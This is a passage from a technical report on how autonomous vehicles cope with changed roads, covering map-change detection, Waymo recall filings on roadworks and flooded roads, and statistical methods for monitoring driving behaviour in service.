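They found these by searching thousands of hours of recordings from a test fleet over more than nine months. One group of reviewers identified possible changes, another confirmed them, and a third described them. The team also estimated how common changes are by dividing the cities into 30-by-30-metre squares and looking at those the fleet had visited at least five times in five months. During that time, about 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

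A fixed 6 km loop crosses about 200 such squares. If the squares changed independently, the chance of at least one change in five months would be 74% at the Pittsburgh rate and 13% at the Palo Alto rate. The true chances are lower because real changes cluster, since a crew usually repaints a whole stretch at once. An operator in a city like Pittsburgh can still expect its map to go out of date somewhere along the loop within a year or so.

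To detect a change automatically, Lambert and Hays draw the stored map as it should appear from the vehicle's front camera. They stack this drawing on the camera image, together with a rough labelling of the road, lane lines and crossings in the image. A neural network classifies whether the two match. Because real changes are rare, they trained it on accurate maps that they had altered, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane.

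The network was right 84% of the time on such artificial changes and 72% on real ones, averaged over changed and unchanged scenes, where guessing would give 50%. In the real test, it recognised 67% of the changed scenes and 78% of the unchanged ones. Real changes can be subtle, such as one line removed from an otherwise matching scene. Testing only on artificial changes would have overstated the network's accuracy.

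The test also counted only changes within 20 metres. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, and the vehicle in the earlier amber-light example needed 39 metres to stop. Lambert and Hays say such a model is still far from accurate enough for use in a vehicle. The false alarms in more than a fifth of unchanged scenes would also be a problem for a live warning, which a later section covers.

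They deliberately left out most roadworks, although temporary changes are far more common in cities than permanent ones. They argue that the vehicle's object detection should deal with cones and barriers. ROADWork shows how demanding this task is for the detector.

### When the cones and the map disagree

Suppose the map places the centre of the lane at 0 metres and a row of cones indicates a new centre 1.5 metres to the left. Software often combines two measurements by weighting each according to its precision. If the map is normally accurate to 10 cm and the estimate from the cones to 30 cm, the weights are 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.3² = 11. The combined estimate is:

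*(100 × 0 + 11 × 1.5) / (100 + 11) = 0.15 m*

The vehicle would move 15 cm to the left and drive into the cones. The averaging method assumes that both sources measure the same lane with small random errors. Here the map describes a lane that no longer exists, so the software should give it no weight, however precise it was when new.

The software therefore has to decide whether the map still applies before it combines anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lane has shifted at one place in 1,000. A complete row of cones across the mapped lane appears at 90% of shifted places and at one in 10,000 of the others. When the vehicle detects such a row, the odds of a shift are:

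*(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 9 to 1*

This gives a probability of 90%. Suppose a few cones have fallen over. A broken row like this appears at 30% of shifted places and at one in 1,000 of the others, perhaps because contractors leave cones by the road. The odds of a shift then fall to 0.3 to 1, or a probability of 23%. If the software stops following the map once the probability reaches 50%, a few fallen cones switch the vehicle from the new lane to the old one.

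The calculation is reasonable, but the hard switch at the end is a weakness, because at a probability of 23% the mapped lane is still much too risky to drive in at normal speed. The vehicle could instead slow down and look for free space in both lanes until the evidence is clearer. Its response to missing cones would then be more gradual, but it would also slow down for some cones that mean nothing.

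### Driving with and without a stored map

Developers disagree about how much a vehicle should depend on its map. Lambert and Hays describe one use in which the map limits the vehicle to a set of legal "rails" and helps it obey local rules. But they warn that using a map as a hard constraint can lead to confident but wrong assumptions.

Without a stored lane map, the vehicle has to work out the lanes as it drives. This avoids relying on an outdated lane layout, but the vehicle can't detect what is hidden behind a truck or around a bend. In 2021, Lambert and Hays considered maps produced this way much less useful for planning than stored ones. The technology has since advanced, and Waymo's 2025 account, for example, describes a component that produces detailed maps while driving.

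A middle course is to give the network the old map as one of its inputs. *Mind the map!* (2023) trains a network this way on deliberately altered maps, so that it has to estimate the current lanes from both the old map and the sensor data. The paper could not use Lambert and Hays's dataset for testing, because the dataset records only whether the old map fits and does not include the new one.

The three designs should differ in what they do on a changed road:

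| Change | Map as a fixed constraint | Map as one input | No stored lane map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow hides the lines | Keeps to the mapped lane, even where a snowbank covers part of it | Can keep to the lane and avoid the bank, if it detects the bank | Infers the lane from road edges and traffic |
| New lines, old map | Follows the old lane | Depends on the weight it gives the map | Follows the new lines, or leftover paint |
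| Cones move the lane | Stops, or drives towards the cones | Depends on how it resolves the conflict | Follows the cones, if it recognises them |
| A hedge hides a sign | Already has the sign's content | Already has the sign's content | Has to wait until the sign is visible |

This is reasoning from how the designs work. Measuring the difference would require driving systems of each kind through the same streets before and after a change. The datasets above contain roads and sensor data but no driving decisions by such systems.

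The case against using a map as a fixed constraint seems strong, since lanes change and the operator may not hear about it in time. It is less clear that a vehicle should have no map, because it can then depend on particular objects instead. The camera-driven model SimLingo still did worse in simulation when the cones were removed from roadworks. For a shuttle on a fixed loop, where the operator can update the map every day, a map that the software can overrule is probably better. The rule for overruling it then needs its own tests, with cones missing, moved and left behind.

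### An error in position is not yet an error in driving

Nearly all of these results measure how well software finds the vehicle's position or recognises what is around it. Errors in these tasks often don't change how the vehicle drives. The shuttle has 55 cm on each side in its lane, so a passenger would not notice the difference of under 4 cm between the best and worst lidar drives in Toronto. Even the 41 cm error along the farm road matters little between junctions, though at a stop line it could put the front of the vehicle in a cyclist's path.

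A low average error can also hide a brief but dangerous one. Suppose a suburban drive lasts about 18 minutes, with ten lidar scans a second (some 10,600 in all), and the sideways error is 2.5 cm except for one second when it jumps to half a metre. The usual summary, the root mean square error, rises only from 2.5 to 2.9 cm. Half a metre is almost all of the shuttle's margin, yet this drive would still look better than the one of 4 December 2020 in the table above. The largest error at each place is therefore more informative about brittleness than the average over the whole drive.

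The path predictions in ROADWork are closer to driving. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model to predict the route a car took through each work zone, and 75% of its predicted paths were within half a degree of the real one, or 44 cm at 50 metres. In one sequence, the model predicted a path through work-zone objects and corrected it as the car came nearer. The recorded car followed its driver's route whatever the model predicted, so the recording can't show whether a vehicle following these predictions would have steered late or braked, or whether its planner would have rejected the bad path at once.

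An operator with recordings of its own route can also replay a June drive and a November drive through the complete driving software and compare the planned path and speed at every point on the loop. Other traffic will differ between the drives, so the comparison works best on empty stretches and with several drives from each month. It would have revealed the shuttle's 75 cm shift towards the cycle track as soon as the software planned it, even if every position estimate that day was accurate to a few centimetres.

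## What recall filings show about roadworks and flooded roads

In the United States, some of the mistakes that commercial robotaxis make on changed roads become public through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. The report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet and usually fixes defects by sending out new software. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains that the company treats such a recall as notice of a planned fix, and the vehicles stay on the road. Waymo writes the reports, so they give its own account of each failure.

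### Into closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July 2026, contains the fullest account of a roadworks failure. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS, all able to use freeways without a driver.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One vehicle passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered freeway roadworks |
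| 19 April | Five more did the same |
| From 20 April | A safety committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until operational measures were in place |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving again, until Waymo could find and address the root causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
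| 16 June | Waymo began to update the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles had the update |

The Phoenix roadworks were "pre-planned", so the road authority and its contractor knew about them in advance. The measures that followed included better awareness of freeway closures, but a month later the Bay Area vehicles entered closed lanes in a different way, from the lane alongside. The filing does not say whether Waymo knew about those closures beforehand. It also mentions "other events" without describing them, so there may have been more than 13 events.

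According to Waymo's filing, a vehicle might enter roadworks and keep driving at speed because it fails to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritises avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the filing, Waymo does not say how many of the seven vehicles had each problem or what the other hazards were.

The new software recognises freeway roadworks better and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may already be in a construction zone, and improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Separately from the software update, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that has entered one.

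CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said that when his robotaxi met merging lanes, construction signs and lights in May, "it sped up". Police chased the car before it left the highway. The car may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or it may have accelerated to get clear of merging traffic.

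### Two faults with the same result

The two explanations involve different parts of the software. A vehicle fails to perceive when its description of its surroundings lacks something that should affect its driving, and fails to respond when the description includes that thing but the vehicle still chooses the wrong action.

A simplified planner shows why an observer at the roadside would find them hard to tell apart. Suppose it gives every possible path a score and takes the path with the lowest. Staying in the open lane scores 30, because a car ahead is braking. Moving between the cones scores *p × K*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the lane is closed and *K* is the penalty for entering a closed lane. All the figures are invented.

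| Case | *p* | *K* | Cost of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stays in lane |
| Fails to recognise the closure | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Crosses |
| Recognises it but ranks it too low | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | Crosses |

A witness would see the same manoeuvre in the last two cases, so investigators would need the vehicle's logs to tell whether *p* was low. A check for collisions alone would not flag the path, because cones on a freeway stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. Waymo's remedy addresses both faults by improving recognition and raising the priority of roadworks, and the lower speed reduces the harm if both still go wrong.

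With *K* at 100, this planner's choice switches when *p* falls below 0.3, so a missing cone could change it. The right penalty is also hard to choose. A careful human driver might cross a line of cones to avoid a serious crash, so a planner that never did so would also be faulty. The defect described in the filing is that the vehicle crosses the cones for a hazard that doesn't justify it, and then drives on at speed.

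### Water that the vehicle had detected

In the flooded-road recall, Waymo says more clearly which part failed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, where the floodwater swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April, but the filing's chronology does not include that event.

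This looks like a failure to respond, but perception may have contributed. Detecting water is easier than measuring its depth, since five centimetres and fifty can look the same from above. Driving on slowly is sensible in shallow water but dangerous in deep water, and if the software recorded only "potentially untraversable" water, the planner had no depth estimate to use. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another driver may hit the stationary car. The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that Waymo's vehicles were more likely to stop on slower ones.

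Waymo's first remedy did not change that choice. On 20 April, the day of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its 3,791 driverless vehicles could operate. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the company described limiting access during intense rain to areas prone to flash floods. A restriction like this can take effect within hours, but it protects a vehicle only where someone has predicted the flood. The April restrictions were apparently not enough. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

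In its 6 May filing, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied that the filing lacked a description of a remedy and required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one by the end of November 2026. For the freeway recall, it began installing new software four weeks after the Bay Area events. The difference might reflect how hard it is to judge water depth, but Waymo has not explained it.

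### Gates, school buses and a police officer

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how its system detected "or" responded to them, without specifying which. NHTSA had listed seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. The system could plausibly have failed to detect a chain. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 17 cm apart at 50 metres, and a chain 3 cm thick can hang between two of them. A closed gate is much larger, so a failure to respond is more plausible in that case.

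In two other recalls, the vehicle responded correctly at first but did not keep doing so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. They had evidently detected something that required a stop.

The other concerns an officer directing traffic by hand on 8 May 2026. As AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the filing, the robotaxi stopped when the officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the robotaxi moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Perception was correct at each moment, because the officer was out of sight, but the software apparently did not keep the instruction in force until someone cancelled it. A test on single images would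 miss this fault, as would a simulation that started after the officer had disappeared.

| Case | What the vehicle had detected | What it did | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | Did not recognise the closure signs | Drove past them | To perceive |
| Bay Area cones | Unclear | Drove between them at speed | To perceive, to respond, or both |
| Flooded road | Water that might be impassable | Slowed but did not stop | To respond, perhaps without knowing the depth |
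| Chains and gates | Unclear | Hit them | Either |
| School buses | Enough to stop | Set off too early | To respond |
| Hand signals | The officer, then an apparently clear junction | Stopped, then set off | To retain an instruction |

More images of roadworks might help with the first case, since detectors do poorly on signs and barriers unlike those in their training data, but they would do little for the school buses. An operator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by replaying a log and correcting the description of the scene by hand. Perception was at fault if the planner then produces a safe manoeuvre, but better sensors won't help if it produces the same manoeuvre as before.

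### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The June software did not fix the freeway problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo responded with recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Unlike the June recall, it includes the sixth generation of Waymo's system.

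The three incidents on 9 November are the most informative. According to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report in translation, Waymo had narrowed its approved operating conditions three days earlier to reduce exposure to closed lanes. The vehicles still drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. A partial restriction like this depends on knowing where the closures are. Heavy rain can be forecast, but a closure may start early or extend further than planned, and a vehicle that relies on the schedule will not be prepared for it.

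By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, was concerned. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates two of the events behind the ban. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred the company's driverless vehicles from all California freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy.

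The filings describe 13 events over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The remedy may have helped more than these counts suggest, because Waymo's vehicles may have passed more closures in the autumn. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its fleet was larger by autumn. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that the company expanded its California service area in August. The failure rate per closure fell by 15% if the vehicles passed the same number of closures in both periods, and by more than 80% if they passed five times as many in the autumn.

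Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. Officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least five violations after Waymo's software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

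### Brittleness or a missing ability

A failure counts as brittle only if the system handles a closely similar situation well. The hand-signal collision fits this definition best, because the vehicle had responded correctly to the same instruction a few seconds earlier. It waited at first, then went after briefly losing sight of the officer as traffic passed, although the officer's instruction had not changed.

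The Bay Area events may also be examples of brittle behaviour. The fleet had been carrying passengers on freeways for months, so it had presumably passed many rows of cones on the correct side. If another hazard nearby changed that choice when it should not have, the parameter sweeps found the same kind of reversal in simulation. The filing supports this reading by listing priority as a problem, but it describes no closure that the vehicles handled correctly.

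The Phoenix case is harder to classify. The first measures there aimed partly to improve awareness of closures, so the vehicles may have depended on advance information to avoid closed ramps. The failure was brittle if they could usually read ramp-closure signs but missed these because of their position or wording. If they could seldom read such signs, they lacked that ability, and accurate closure data had kept the problem from showing.

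The flood failure looks more like a missing ability than brittleness, at least on fast roads. Nothing in the filing suggests that a small change in the scene would have made the vehicle stop. Waymo could keep its fleet off roads likely to flood. Because it could not identify in advance which closures would confuse its vehicles, it eventually had to keep them off freeways.

Waymo's next tests should depend on whether the software lacks an ability or is brittle. Testing the new software on a few dozen floods of different depths would show whether it has gained the missing ability to stop. To check a fix for a brittle failure at a road closure, testers would have to vary the cones, the traffic and the vehicle's position around each known incident, because passing a reconstruction of the original closure would prove little.

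### How many closures went well

The filings cannot show how common these failures are, because Waymo has not published how many closures its vehicles met or how many they handled correctly. Thirteen entries would be 2.6% of 500 closures or 0.026% of 50,000. The field for the cause of the defect is also blank in the freeway, flood and gate reports. Waymo may know the root causes of the freeway failures, since in May it had restricted freeway driving until it identified them, but the amended filing gives only the two broad failure modes.

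The 13 vehicles may not represent 13 different failures. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events happened on another. If the vehicles in each group met the same closure, the filing describes as few as two or three road layouts. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, much as the automated simulation search described earlier found one failure many times.

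Engineers could settle much of the argument about brittleness with the logs from those days. If 40 Waymos passed the Bay Area closure on 18 May, and 33 stayed in the open lane while seven crossed, engineers could compare the two groups and look for the small difference that mattered. If only seven came near the closure and all of them crossed, the system probably could not handle that layout at all. Waymo can make this comparison, but outsiders can't from a recall report.

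The number of recalls is a poor measure of how often the vehicles fail. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts earlier recalls on any subject, while Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts only similar cases and so calls the November recall the second of 2026. One recall may also follow a single accident, as the flood recall did, or 16, as the gate recall did. To meet its reporting duties, Waymo decided on the gate recall more than four months after every vehicle had the new software. A company that reports promptly may therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

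Nearly all this evidence concerns Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the company as the virtually undisputed leader of the robotaxi business, so it has had far more opportunities to fail in public than its competitors. The article also mentions a federal investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, opened a day after that service began in Austin, but does not link it to roadworks. None of the Waymo recalls above concerns snow or ice. Waymo's freeway service ran only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where snow is rare, so the lack of winter failures on freeways does not show that its vehicles can handle winter conditions.

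### Waymo and its critics

Waymo presents the recalls as evidence that its safety process works. In May it restricted freeway driving before the regulator required it to, told state and federal officials, and reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* called the November recalls "standard steps" as the company moves to more complex driving. Waymo also says its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

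The California DMV considered Waymo's freeway operation an "imminent hazard" because vehicles kept entering places where people were working. According to the DMV, this continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. Infobae reports a related concern from transport unions and associations of road workers, who say that crews often prevent accidents by making eye contact with a driver or signalling to them, which is impossible when the car has no driver. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including failures to obey emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority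 of rides are uneventful.

Both sides can be right about their own figures. Suppose 0.1% of Waymo's driving takes place near roadworks and its vehicles are ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, but 95% safer everywhere else. If human drivers crash at the same rate in both places, Waymo's overall rate is:

*0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06*

Its vehicles would still have 94% fewer crashes than human drivers, because a tenfold risk to people inside roadworks would barely change the average.

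The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the 11 autumn incidents were independent and each had a 24% chance of a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. They were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence further. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, even if Waymo is much safer than human drivers overall.

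The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV's public statement sets no pass rate. Waymo could make a much stronger case by publishing how many road closures its vehicles encountered, how many they handled without help, and how often remote staff had to intervene.

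## Detecting in service that a change has altered behaviour

When a shuttle starts to drift towards a cycle track in November, its operator needs to know whether the road or the vehicle has changed since the tests, and whether the shuttle now drives differently. Fresh paint changes the road but may not affect the driving, and a software update can change the driving on a road that looks the same as it did in June. An operator that monitors only the road will therefore get many alarms about changes that don't matter, while monitoring only the driving will reveal a problem after the vehicle has already behaved badly at least once.

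### Comparing the road with the stored map

To check a prior map, the software works out where the vehicle is, takes the lines and crossings that the map places nearby, and looks for each of them in the sensor data. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network that receives the stored map and live camera images. The network gives every stored element a confidence score, which should be high if the element is still there and low if it has gone. It also outputs elements that are missing from the map. The software ignores the outdated elements when it calculates the vehicle's position, and a cloud service combines the results from many vehicles into an updated map.

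The network that Lambert and Hays built caught 67% of visible changes but gave a false alarm in 22% of unchanged scenes. Those false alarms matter because real changes are rare. They estimate that a vehicle has about a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of being in a 30-metre square where the lanes or crossings have changed. In a million visits to squares of that size, about 55 would involve a change. The network would detect 37 of them and give about 220,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 6,000 would be real.

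Combining several passes makes detection much more reliable. The survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) distinguishes detection in a single pass from detection over several. A single pass is limited to what the sensors can see at the time, and a parked car may cover the line. Suppose the operator sends someone to look only if at least six of ten passes report a mismatch. With the rates above, and if the passes were independent, this rule would catch 79% of changes and raise a false alarm at about 1% of unchanged places. In practice, the same shadow or patch of sealant may cause the network to make the same error on every pass, so the true gain is smaller.

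A map check also misses some changes by design. Lambert and Hays want their detector to ignore seasons, lighting and faded markings, because none of these moves a lane. That is sensible for keeping a map up to date, but it means the detector would not flag the thin paint that misled the shuttle.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor compares the live image with the images the perception software was trained on. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A large pretrained vision model turns each training image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its content and appearance, and the monitor learns which vectors are common. In service, it converts each new image into a vector, scores how typical it is of the training images, and raises an alarm if the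 score falls below a threshold.

The simplest score compares the new vector *f* with the average training vector *m*:

*score = (f · m) / (|f| |m|)*

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, here one for the new image and one for the average of the training images, so it is 1 if they point the same way. It is quick to calculate but crude. If half the training images show day and half show night, the average lies between the two and may resemble neither. A Gaussian mixture model avoids this by describing the training data as several clusters and counting a new image as familiar if it lies near any one of them.

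Keser and colleagues tested four pretrained models on 12 real and synthetic datasets, which included fog and unfamiliar objects on the road. A monitor that combined these models with a description of the training data detected unfamiliar images better than existing methods did. When the team removed the images that the monitor rated most unfamiliar, a separate network labelled the remaining ones more accurately. This is evidence that the monitor's alarms were somewhat related to the network's errors, but it does not show that they were related to how a vehicle drives.

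One measure of a monitor's performance sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones also pass. In a moving vehicle, the monitor would reject 5% of familiar images, which at ten images a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Many studies, including *Forecasting the Past* (2026), instead report AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. *Forecasting the Past* looks for shifts in how software predicts traffic, with two unseen cities and with rain, sleet and snow as the changes. AUROC is good for comparing methods, but an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms to expect at a chosen threshold.

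A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for evidence to accumulate. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as finding the moment when prediction errors start to follow a different distribution. It uses a running total called CUSUM:

*W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log(g(x_t) / f(x_t)))*

Here *x_t* is the latest error, *f* is the usual distribution of errors and *g* is the distribution after a change. The total *W* rises when an error fits *g* better than *f*, and falls back towards zero when it fits *f* better. The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a chosen level.

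Suppose errors average 0.4 metres before a change and 0.6 metres after it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in both cases. Each reading then adds 5 × (*x_t* − 0.5), which averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. With ten independent readings a second, an alarm level of 5 detects the change in about a second but may give a false alarm as often as every 15 seconds. A level of 10 takes about two seconds, and false alarms come at least 37 minutes apart on average. Successive readings in a real vehicle are closely related, so false alarms would be more frequent. If the operator does not know *g*, the method uses the smallest shift worth detecting.

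All these monitors detect unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. A carnival float may look very unfamiliar but require only slow driving. The worn line by the cycle track looked much like thousands of other lines, so these monitors could miss the danger it posed.

### Sensor checks and notices of roadworks

A vehicle can also monitor its own condition. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-perception and distinguishes a failure, in which a function stops working, from a degradation, in which it works less well. A dead camera is easy to detect because its images stop arriving, but a camera that has turned by half a degree is harder to detect because it still delivers sharp images.

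Comparing two sensors can reveal that one of them has moved. Suppose the software matches poles in the camera image with the same poles in the lidar data, and each match at 50 metres has a random error of about 30 cm. The average over 100 poles is then accurate to about 3 cm, so the 44 cm shift caused by a half-degree rotation of one sensor is easy to detect. The comparison does not show which sensor moved, but checking each one against a target board at a known position in the depot would.

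Comparing vehicles helps to separate wear in the vehicle from wear on the road. If one shuttle's lidar gets a weak return from a certain wall and the others get a normal one, its cover is probably dirty. If all of them get a weak return, the wall may be wet. The comparison is less informative in a small fleet with equally old sensors, since the sensors may all degrade together. Schubert and colleagues describe how a project team can choose such measures but do not describe how often the measures detect a fault.

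The operator may not need to detect planned roadworks if the road authority gives notice of them. A useful notice gives the place, the lanes affected and the start and end times, so the operator's software can match it with the route and then avoid the stretch or warn the vehicle. But the operator can't rely on notices alone, as Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes showed.

An operator can test closure notices much as it would a detector. Suppose that in a year its vehicles meet 200 closures, 190 of which had a notice, and find the lane open at 30 other places where a notice listed a closure. The notices covered 95% of the closures, and 14% of the notices were wrong. The 95% figure is probably too high, because the 200 closures exclude any that had no notice and that the vehicles also failed to detect.

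### Indicators of changed driving

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For the claim that the shuttle stays in its lane on the hospital road, an SPI could be the number of passes per 1,000 in which either side of the shuttle comes within 20 cm of the lane edge. If the number exceeds the threshold, the claim needs to be reviewed, as described in the next section.

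*Safety Monitoring Framework* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), published by the British transport research company TRL, collects examples of the events that developers count. One developer, Woven Planet, records a close call in simulation if the vehicle comes within 25 cm of another road user, would hit it within 1.5 seconds at current speeds, or follows it by less than a second. It counts braking as uncomfortable if deceleration builds up faster than 5 m/s³. Thresholds like these depend on the type of road, because a gap that is normal at a busy junction may be alarming on an open road.

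For detecting change, the most useful comparison is between one place and the same place earlier. Hard braking may be common at a bend with a hidden driveway and rare 200 metres further on, so an average for the route says little about either. The operator also needs to count events per pass rather than per week, or a busier timetable will look like worse driving. Three common indicators have different weaknesses:

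| Indicator at one location | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Late detection, phantom objects, less grip | More cyclists may use the road |
| Sideways offset from the usual path | A wrong lane edge or position estimate | Parked cars may force the vehicle over |
| Requests for remote assistance | The system can't resolve a scene | A new rule about when to ask changes the count |

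A fall in remote-assistance requests isn't always an improvement. The vehicle may have become more capable, or it may just be driving through scenes where it used to stop and request help.

Every pass gives a measurement of sideways offset, so this measure can show small changes early. If the shuttle's position at a bend varies by 10 cm from pass to pass, the average over 100 passes is accurate to about 1 cm, so a steady shift of 5 cm is obvious. As with the position errors described earlier, an average can hide a rare, large shift, so the operator also needs to keep the largest values.

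In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) developed safety performance indicators (SPIs) for a vehicle that runs two driving systems side by side. His software compares the systems' localisation, object detection and planned paths, and flags large differences. He tested it with two research systems on routes through six simulated towns. It detected tailgating and inconsistent localisation, but it also raised false alarms and missed some problems, and he concludes that the thresholds need tuning to each system. In one case it raised an alarm about the number of detected objects because one system had counted objects on the pavement, a difference that may not affect the driving.

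### How often an alarm catches a real rise

Even a perfectly measured indicator can miss a change, because the events it counts are rare. Suppose the shuttles normally brake hard at one bend twice in every 1,000 passes, and worn paint raises the true rate to six. If the operator has set an alarm for six or more events in 1,000 passes, the count could still fall below six by chance and fail to trigger it.

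If events occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number *m*, the chance of an alarm is:

*P(6 or more) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24 + m⁵/120)*

For *m* = 2 this probability is 1.7%, which is the false-alarm rate. For *m* = 6 it is 55%, so the alarm misses a threefold rise in hard braking almost half the time. Lowering the threshold to five events would detect 71% of such rises but triple the false-alarm rate to 5.3%.

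The operator could instead wait for more data or combine several locations:

| What the operator counts | Usual number | Alarm at | False alarms | Rises caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One location, 1,000 passes | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| One location, 3,000 passes | 6 | 12 | 2.0% | 95% |
| Ten locations, 1,000 passes each, rate triples at all ten | 20 | 31 | 1.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten locations, 1,000 passes each, rate triples at one | 20 | 31 | 1.3% | 10% |

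Waiting works well for slow wear but badly for seasons. If the shuttles pass the bend 50 times a day, 3,000 passes take two months, and the low autumn sun may have gone by then.

Pooling events across locations works very well for detecting a change that affects every location, such as a software update or a wet week. It is poor at finding one bad bend, because the four extra events there are lost in the variation at the other nine locations. Pooling can also hide changes that cancel each other. If repainting lowers the rate on one stretch from six to two while wear raises it on another from two to six, the total stays the same. Pooling locations that share a likely cause, such as stretches that face the evening sun, keeps more of the gain and hides less.

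Watching each location separately has a drawback too, because every location can raise a false alarm. With 50 locations and a 1.7% false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of 1,000 passes is 57%. Hard-braking events also tend to cluster, as when the same delivery van causes two in one morning. If they always came in pairs, the false-alarm rate at a single location would rise from 1.7% to 8%. A sensible operator would check the recordings after an alarm before deciding whether anything has changed.

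### Altering the input and checking the output

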